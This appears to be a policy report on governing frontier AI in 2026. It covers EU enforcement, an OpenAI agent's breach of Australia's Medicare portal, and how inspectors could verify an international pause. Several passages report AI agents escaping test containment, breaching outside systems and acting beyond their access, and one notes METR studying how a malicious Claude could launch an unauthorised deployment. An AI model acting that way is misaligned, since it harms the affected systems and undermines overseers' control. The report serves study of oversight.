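Meta accepted the two promises that no regulator could enforce and refused the code, which a regulator would use to judge it. This fits a selection effect, where parties join only the rules they already meant to follow. But it doesn't prove one, because Meta's objections may have been sincere, and refusing the code did not free it from the Act. Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse, so a company's choices may depend as much on its relations with a government as on how burdensome the rule is.

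### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitored models already on the market. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their Article 55 duties.

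The second set of requests is useful evidence of how well rules work without enforcement. The duty to publish a training summary is one of the less demanding in the Act and had applied to new models for a year by then, yet more than 30 companies had not fulfilled it to the AI Office's satisfaction.

The summer's hacking incidents were a harder case for the Commission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

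On 6 November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Both companies replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

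In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies. It had not yet fined anyone or ordered changes to a model.

The Commission's legal authority may also be uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Commission therefore can't act on them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek similarly argues that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of developing their models. Anthropic's three incidents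 would be a good test of this argument, because Claude got real internet access when a testing partner misconfigured what was meant to be a simulation, and a proper risk assessment might have caught that.

If the lawyers are right, the EU could punish a developer for what its model does after release but not for what the model does in the laboratory. This matters more for AI than for most products, because a model can now cause harm outside the company before its release.

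Staffing also limits the AI Office. It has 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but only the 2027 budget can provide them. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

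The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case, against the social network X, in December 2023, and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029, by which time the model in question would be obsolete. The Commission can act faster by accepting binding commitments from a company instead of pursuing a fine. A company might also prefer this, because it would avoid a formal finding that it had broken the law.

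American opposition may slow the Commission further. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026 under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. But unlike Britain's testing institute, the AI Office has a legal right to the information it requests, so companies that stopped cooperating at Washington's request would risk fines.

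### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

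The breach is a test of whether reporting rules help a country that is neither the developer's home country nor a member of the EU. Under the safety chapter of the EU code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, and possibly to national authorities in the EU, within five days of becoming aware of it. The code does not require anyone to tell the Australian government. California's law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It defines them mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, or by a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A minor breach of a foreign website might well fall outside that definition.

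A deadline that runs from the day a company becomes aware of a breach also gives it little reason to look for one. Suppose an agent breaches a system on day 0, the company notices on day 70, and it tells the victim on day 90. A five-day rule would move the report up to day 75, while better monitoring could have moved it up by two months. Virkkunen told journalists that AI companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. OpenAI may have been in that position with Medicare, though it had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July.

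Incidents that affect the developer's home government may get a quicker response. The White House's new AI task force took its first action in October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Australia had no comparable leverage over OpenAI. It could only threaten future regulation, which it had begun planning by November.

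A multilateral body could close part of this gap by receiving every report and passing it to the affected country, but the companies would still have to find the breaches first.

### Selection effect or real change?

The dates of the safety frameworks are the clearest sign that a promise changed behaviour. Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one. Nine more companies did so afterwards, several just before the deadline. Some might have published one anyway, but that many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few months by coincidence, so the summit probably led companies to write policies. Writing a policy is easy, however, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave suggest that many companies put little effort into theirs.

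Some policies placed real burdens on developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, before it had established that the model needed them. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from certain employees with access to them. A company that can change its own rule shortly before it takes effect is much less constrained than one that needs someone else's approval.

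Anthropic's changes in February 2026 are harder to interpret. If the company had promised only what it planned to do anyway, as a selection effect implies, it would have had no need to drop the promise. Dropping it suggests that the promise had begun to constrain the company, or soon would have. So a voluntary promise can require a company to do something it would rather not do, but the company may then withdraw the promise.

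The costliest acts of restraint so far came afterwards, when OpenAI and then Anthropic delayed training for weeks at a time. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to wait, and no statute required either company to do so. Months of security incidents, the threat of regulation and the companies' own safety standards may all have contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each mattered. Altman also said OpenAI would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the postponement did not leave it short of money.

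European rules have changed where some companies sell their models. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable. Meta gave up customers by doing this, although it seems to have been more worried about data protection law than the AI Act. The decision did not make Meta develop the models more slowly or more carefully, and people elsewhere could still use them.

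## Could an international body detect a breach in time?

The European Commission learned of some of the 2026 hacking incidents from the press, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. Delays like these would do more damage under an agreement to limit frontier development, because a party that secretly broke the limit might gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed. Inspectors would have to find and confirm a breach early enough for other governments to act before the violator gained that lead.

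### What inspectors could observe

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that declared computing power went to the uses its owner reported and that nobody is using a large amount of undeclared computing power. Undeclared activity is hard to detect even for the IAEA, which has decades of practice. Nuclear Engineering International reports in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the IAEA concluded all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states that year, but in 61 others it could conclude this only for declared material.

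A body could begin by recording who owns the specialised chips that train frontier models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, three companies supply the fast memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore count new chips where they are made. Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for.

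Researchers can already compile records of who owns AI chips, but these don't show where a chip is or what it is doing. Software could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, because no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. It puts location checks and a chip registry in the "near-term" group, which needs engineering but no fundamental research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body keep the registry and oversee chip production while national intelligence agencies look for violations, but governments have not created such a body.

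Inspectors can already use satellite images to find large data centres without the host country's permission. The images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts treat as a unit of computing power. But the images show only the outside of a building, and smaller data centres are hard to tell apart from other commercial buildings. Electricity records, which utilities already collect, show how heavily a known site is being used, but not whether its chips are training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such records would raise a false alarm.

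Checking a cap on training requires more detail, because inspectors must know which computations the chips performed. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but these records don't cover a developer's own data centres. Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements have all relied on companies' self-reported figures.

Researchers have proposed several ways to check those figures:

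- A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could repeat samples of the work to see whether they get the same result. In the example of the five governments, this could show whether 232 days of electricity went into one model or two.
- Inspectors could record a hash, a short code that identifies data without revealing it, for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out this method, which covers only data centres that inspectors know about.
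- Chips could count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get them into wide use.

None of these three methods is ready to verify a treaty. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Tests of finished models can also supply evidence of a breach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms, one of which is to look for gains in capability that a developer's declared work does not explain. Evaluators can already test any model they have access to. But a surprising score could come from either a breach or a better method that the agreement allows, and the score alone doesn't show which.

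People who work for a developer may know about a breach. American regulators have stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI body could do the same at the largest developers. It could also reward whistleblowers. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up whistleblower schemes for AI without new technology, but that their success would depend on how many people knew about a breach and how loyal they were.

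Staff reports matter most for detecting breaches of limits on research. Scher cites an estimate that companies developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips. Satellite images and electricity records would not reveal work that small, although developers need far more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough to interview and monitor. But AI systems may soon do much of this research, and a secret project would then need fewer people who might report it.

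Inspection powers also work only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

### How fast nuclear inspectors have to be

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA based its goals for how quickly to detect a diversion of nuclear material on the time a state would need to make a weapon. The glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency uses the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

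| Material a state might divert | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The agency could accept longer delays in a state where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It planned its accounting checks to have either a 90 or a 20 per cent chance of discovering a diversion, depending on the level of assurance it wanted.

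These goals are less strict than they look. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) objected that a state could turn metal into bomb parts well before the one-month deadline. Even a month would be too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and perhaps for the agency to report to the UN Security Council. Cochran added that limited money and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

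An AI inspectorate would need to estimate how long a secret programme would take to gain a decisive lead, as its equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time. The IAEA's conversion times are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but the AI estimate would probably change while an agreement was in force.

### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models this change for two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, a process called diffusion. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the follower draws closer, so catching up takes longer than the original six months. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catching up takes

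T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months,

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice the original lead. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, has a similar starting point of 12 months.

Suppose that both countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. The gap between them stays the same, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. An inspectorate that took ten months to discover a breach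 would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later it would discover the breach only after the follower had caught up.

Whether the pause lasts depends on what cheating is worth. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If inspectors discover the breach within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Inspectors who would discover a breach at an average rate of m per month have a chance of 1 − e^(−mw) of doing so within a window of w months. Pausing is worth at least as much as cheating when

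2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032 to deter cheating, which gives inspectors a 32 per cent chance of discovering the breach in time. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Since m multiplied by the window must reach 0.383, the shortest workable window is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

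| Case | Shortest catch-up time that still allows cooperation | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8, the end of the model's range |
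| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

Matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe while both countries comply. In Gan's example, that risk falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the pause worth more, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation doesn't collapse in month 31.8, because by then less of the 36-month pause remains than a cheat would need to catch up. The scheduled restart would come first, so the game no longer applies. At double the cost, the follower's 12-month catch-up time is already too short for cooperation to hold on the first day.

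Equally matched countries need more monitoring because each has less time to respond. The follower in the main example depends mostly on the leader's discoveries, and has less to learn from them as it catches up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could rely on its own research, which doesn't diminish as the gap closes. Starting six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. Cooperation then depends on how long a lead must be to decide the contest. In Gan's example, cooperation never works if six months is enough, but it can last until month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months.

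If Gan's result about countries also applies to companies, the closely matched American developers would be especially hard to hold to a pause. However, a national regulator could monitor them more closely than one country can usually monitor another.

In Gan's example, a secret advance has a 68 per cent chance of escaping discovery until it is too late at the minimum level of monitoring. Cheating isn't worthwhile on average, but that is little reassurance if one success could lead to a catastrophe. A 90 per cent chance of timely discovery, the IAEA's higher standard, would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even at the start.

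The dates also depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and on the assumption that a leader overtaken during the pause has lost the race. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after it restarts. The payoffs also assume milder dangers than the rest of the model. When Gan uses the model's own risks, 2.3 per cent for a pause and 80 per cent for a race, a leader that discovered an early breach would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart would not be believable until safety research had made racing less dangerous, and cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

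Gan's model has other important gaps. It covers only two countries and leaves out the contest between each government and its own AI companies, false alarms by inspectors, and renegotiation. The finding that the response window shrinks is more reliable than the dates, since the window shrank in every version of the model that began with one. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year American and Chinese pause, which is long enough for the shrinking window to matter a good deal. In Gan's model, slower growth in computing power would keep the window open longer, and cheaper monitoring would let cooperation survive with a shorter window.

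### The enforcement breaking point

Gan's response window shrinks because countries acquire more chips. Developers are also learning to reach the same capability with less computation, which makes a breach harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the amount of computing power below which a control stops working. They apply it to three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips.

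Because monitoring works chip by chip, it can still work when a violation needs fewer chips, but it becomes more expensive as more organisations become able to break the rules. If inspectors were unsure about a monitored site, they could cut its power. If they lost track of new chips, governments could halt production at the few factories able to make them. Monitoring sites and tracking new chips are probably harder than this suggests, because Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately consider only what is technically possible. A government might refuse to shut down a data centre worth billions on suspicion alone.

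Finding undeclared chips is likely to fail first. Suppose a site contains 10,000 chips, about the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as in the example of the five governments. The time inspectors have to find the site depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires.

| Computation needed for a dangerous model | Time the site would need |
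|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | About 3 years and 2 months |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 116 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 12 days |

For a training run of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors could check satellite images every few months and still have time to act. For one of 10²⁵, they would need to know about the site before training began. If the required computation halved every year, it would fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ in about six and a half years. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed already set different thresholds for prohibition, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

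The satellite limit rests on one analysis of open sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Still, a training cap that inspectors can verify today might become unverifiable within a few years, even if nobody cheats. Limits on research into more efficient training could slow this down, which is one reason to want the restrictions Scher studies. But outsiders can see very little of small experiments, so those limits would be among the hardest to verify.

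### Secrets, leaks and internal models

An inspector would most want to examine a developer's model weights, training methods and code, which are also its most valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem at centrifuge plants such as Urenco's. According to an analysis by Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, inspectors have since 1995 been able to wipe surfaces inside a plant and analyse the particles, which can show that the operator has made highly enriched uranium. At the time of the analysis, however, they still could not tell whether a plant was making more low-enriched uranium than it declared.

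Nobody has yet tested an equally discreet method for AI on this scale. Hashed traffic records are one candidate. Scher suggests another, in which an AI system would read a developer's code and report only whether it contained prohibited research. Inspectors would have to ensure that the system reviewed all the code and that nobody had manipulated it into missing something.

Leaks could do more harm in AI than in most industries. A rival that copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips, whereas a rival that learned how a centrifuge worked would still have to build thousands of them. An international inspectorate would probably employ people from competing countries, and a company might worry that an auditor with several clients would carry ideas between them. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could compromise sensitive information. They recommend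 examining only large-scale computing and using devices that all sides have vetted. Aarne and Petrie describe how two groups of countries that distrust each other could share such a device. Each group would build its own security processor, both processors would check the same data, and the device would lock if their results differed. This design would cost more, and both sides would still have to trust the device's protective casing.

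Outsiders can test a released model fairly easily, but a developer may use a stronger one internally for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay lets a firm build a secret lead. An international body would therefore need access before release, which developers have sometimes granted. Wiblin (2026) describes METR's assessments of models that companies still use only internally. One METR tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a malicious version of Claude could launch an unauthorised deployment there. But METR was studying what the model might get away with, not whether the company was keeping to a limit, and a company hiding a breach would have little reason to invite outsiders in.

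Governments have a similar reason to refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. Suppose a rival needs to see at least 60 per cent of a country's data centres to be confident in an agreement, but the country thinks showing more than 40 per cent would expose its military. No inspection plan can meet both conditions, even if each country would prefer a joint pause to a race. Coe and Vaynman see this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control.

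One danger of monitoring is that it reveals more than it needs to. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information collected to check an agreement can also expose a country's other capabilities or give a rival targets. A complete registry of AI chips and their locations would help inspectors, but also anyone planning to attack the data centres. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that countries don't want to lose valuable civilian uses because of military limits. The same AI data centre could serve hospitals, banks and an army, so inspectors checking one customer's work could see signs of another's.

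Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections anyway. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible. During such periods, countries that already expected their rival to deceive them took a calculated risk and signed agreements with intensive verification.

Gan's model includes only the resource cost of monitoring, not the security cost that worries Coe and Vaynman. Adding the security cost would make cooperation harder. In the main example, cooperation fails from the first day if the total cost of monitoring rises by about three-quarters. Fear of leaks could raise the cost by that much, even if the inspections themselves were cheap.

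## Which designs could bind several developers at once?

Even if inspectors find a breach in time, they can stop it only if governments have already agreed which companies the rule covers and what happens to violators. Researchers have proposed several designs since 2023, which differ most in how they treat countries that refuse to join. Developers based in those countries could otherwise keep racing.

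### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a country's regulation of its firms, not the firms themselves. The idea borrows from aviation audits and the money-laundering lists, and it leaves out military AI. A country would earn its certificate in four steps:

1. Governments found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
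2. The country writes those standards into its own law, for example by licensing developers and making them liable for harm.
3. The organisation checks the law and how well the country enforces it, then grants or refuses the certificate.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and can also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both bans itself to earn a certificate. Each new member would then make staying out more expensive.

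Suppose a country earns 10 a year from exporting AI products, and regulating them to the required standard would cost it 4. If certified countries buy 30 per cent of those exports, staying out costs it 3, so it stays out. If they buy 50 per cent, staying out costs 5, so it joins. The scheme grows only if the first members buy more than 40 per cent, which is one reason the largest markets matter.

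A ban on importing products made with uncertified models would be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether such a model helped to design a car or write its software. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests a simpler penalty, which is to make market access depend on meeting global safety standards. That could work for products a developer sells under its own name. Chips are even easier to control because they are physical goods made in a few factories.

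### Licences and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes enforcement mainly through access to chips, at two levels. Each government would first regulate its own developers. A company would have to notify the government before a very large training run, and might later have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. It would also have to secure its model weights, let auditors see how it uses its largest data centres, and share the results of safety tests. A company that refused would be barred from accumulating enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

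In one design, an International AI Agency would monitor whether national rules meet a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips.

Belfield notes that each type of nuclear equipment under one set of export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He expects that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest AI companies, but acknowledges that the case weakens if developers learn to train frontier models with much less computing power.

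Belfield's last proposal goes further by having the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project. That could end the race among the companies that joined, but Chinese developers would then face one larger rival.

### A treaty that can halt development

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would apply only above a threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

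That would be a large change for the institutes, none of which can now enter a company on the network's authority. A pause would also have to withstand objections from the developer's home state. Britain's institute lost access to unreleased models after only a request from the White House.

The treaty's reach depends on where governments set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The data centre in the five-government example would reach the lowest threshold in ten seconds. That threshold would also have covered GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which used about 2 × 10²¹ operations. A treaty at that level would regulate many harmless projects.

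The institutes would also need evidence strong enough to justify a pause. In 2024 Britain's institute said that its tests could not certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues, citing Righetti, describe a related weakness. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice build a weapon. If the institutes must prove danger, an unclear result lets the developer continue, whereas it would stop the developer under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, which requires the developer to prove safety.

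### A pause led by two governments

Other proposals start with the United States and China, the two home states that matter most. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, describe a coalition led by these two countries. The coalition would cap the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research, and track chips to check compliance, but people could go on using today's AI applications. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, is built around the same two countries.

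This design needs the fewest signatures to cover most of the frontier, but it has the weakest formal penalty. No court or agency can force either government to comply, so each relies mainly on its ability to restart development, as in Gan's model.

A pause between the United States and China would put more pressure on outsiders than certification without China could. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China is the likeliest alternative supplier. If both refused to sell to a country outside the agreement, that country would have trouble finding another seller.

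### A newcomer outside the scheme

In an invented example, a new company in a non-member country plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, three times the members' limit of 10²⁷. The country has 20,000 advanced chips, and the company has ordered 100,000 more. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as before, the run would take about 289 days on all 120,000 chips.

Under certification, members block the chip order because the country has no certificate. With its existing chips, the company would need about four years and nine months to finish. If better methods halve the computation required every year, it could finish sooner by waiting two years to start, taking about three years and two months in total. Denying the chips therefore delays the company by more than two years but doesn't stop it. The ban is much less effective unless cloud companies in member countries also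 refuse to rent the company computing power.

Suppose the government wants the chips and applies for a certificate. It passes a licensing law, hires inspectors and admits the organisation's auditors. Once it is certified, the 100,000 chips arrive. The national regulator licenses the company to train a model with up to 10²⁷ operations, which takes 96 days. If the company exceeds the limit and the regulator does nothing, the organisation may not notice until its next audit. It can then withdraw the certificate, but the chips are already in the country, and the company can finish its run unless the chips contain a mechanism that lets someone else lock them.

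Direct inspection is difficult from the start because international inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not joined, and a body with nothing to withhold can only ask for access. The site is about twice the size that satellites can reliably detect, so other governments probably know it exists but not what happens there.

If the country joins and accepts resident inspectors, the inspectors could see the run pass the limit on day 96. Other governments would then have about six months to act before the run ended. But the inspectors couldn't switch off the chips, and the home government would still have to order the company to stop.

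Certification gives a country a reason to accept oversight, while inspection reveals a breach much sooner. A scheme could combine them by making resident inspectors a condition of the certificate. Belfield's proposal is a step towards this, since its International AI Agency would eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres.

### What people asked for in 2026

The public appeals of 2026 were much less ambitious than these designs. In all, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not propose a limit or a body to enforce one.

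Fortune (2026) found the letter "slightly vague", perhaps because it was written with the political climate in mind. The US government was already restricting individual models, and Anthropic had suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

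The official page for *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 signatories on launch day: Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, although other leaders could still sign.

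The Call binds nobody. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it doesn't define the thresholds or create an agency. Even if governments built the institution as described, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. But the signatories have more power than the list of missing signatories suggests, because the European Commission can restrict a model in the EU market and the Netherlands is home to the lithography firm ASML.

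France launched its own appeal, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), dated 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the appeal lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

On 13 October, after the summer's hacking incidents, 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked in an open letter for an international body with a narrower job. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks, including the internet, until safer methods exist. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the body would set standards for containing such models, and developers would have to report every containment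 failure to it. The body would eventually publish the reports.

Such a registry would not slow development, and the recommendations included no penalty for failing to report. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, did not sign and has mostly blamed the incidents on engineering failures. If he is right, containment standards are still useful, but the incidents provide little evidence that training needs to be limited.

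Amodei made the most detailed request on 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked Congress for five rules:

- Developers must assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators must have access inside companies similar to that of employees.
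- Developers must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government can stop training or deployment if capabilities pass set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

These rules would bind only the American developers. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He hopes this will preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful.

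Amodei put that lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed each new model by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations of models. The real delay should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar thought slowing down was not enough and promoted a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

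| Design or request | Who is bound | What triggers action | Penalty | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Governments, and developers through national law | Regulation below the standard | Loss of the certificate | Lose chips and markets |
| Licences and chip agreement (Belfield) | Governments, and developers through licences | A very large training run, or weak national rules | No large stock of chips; no chip imports | Cannot import advanced chips |
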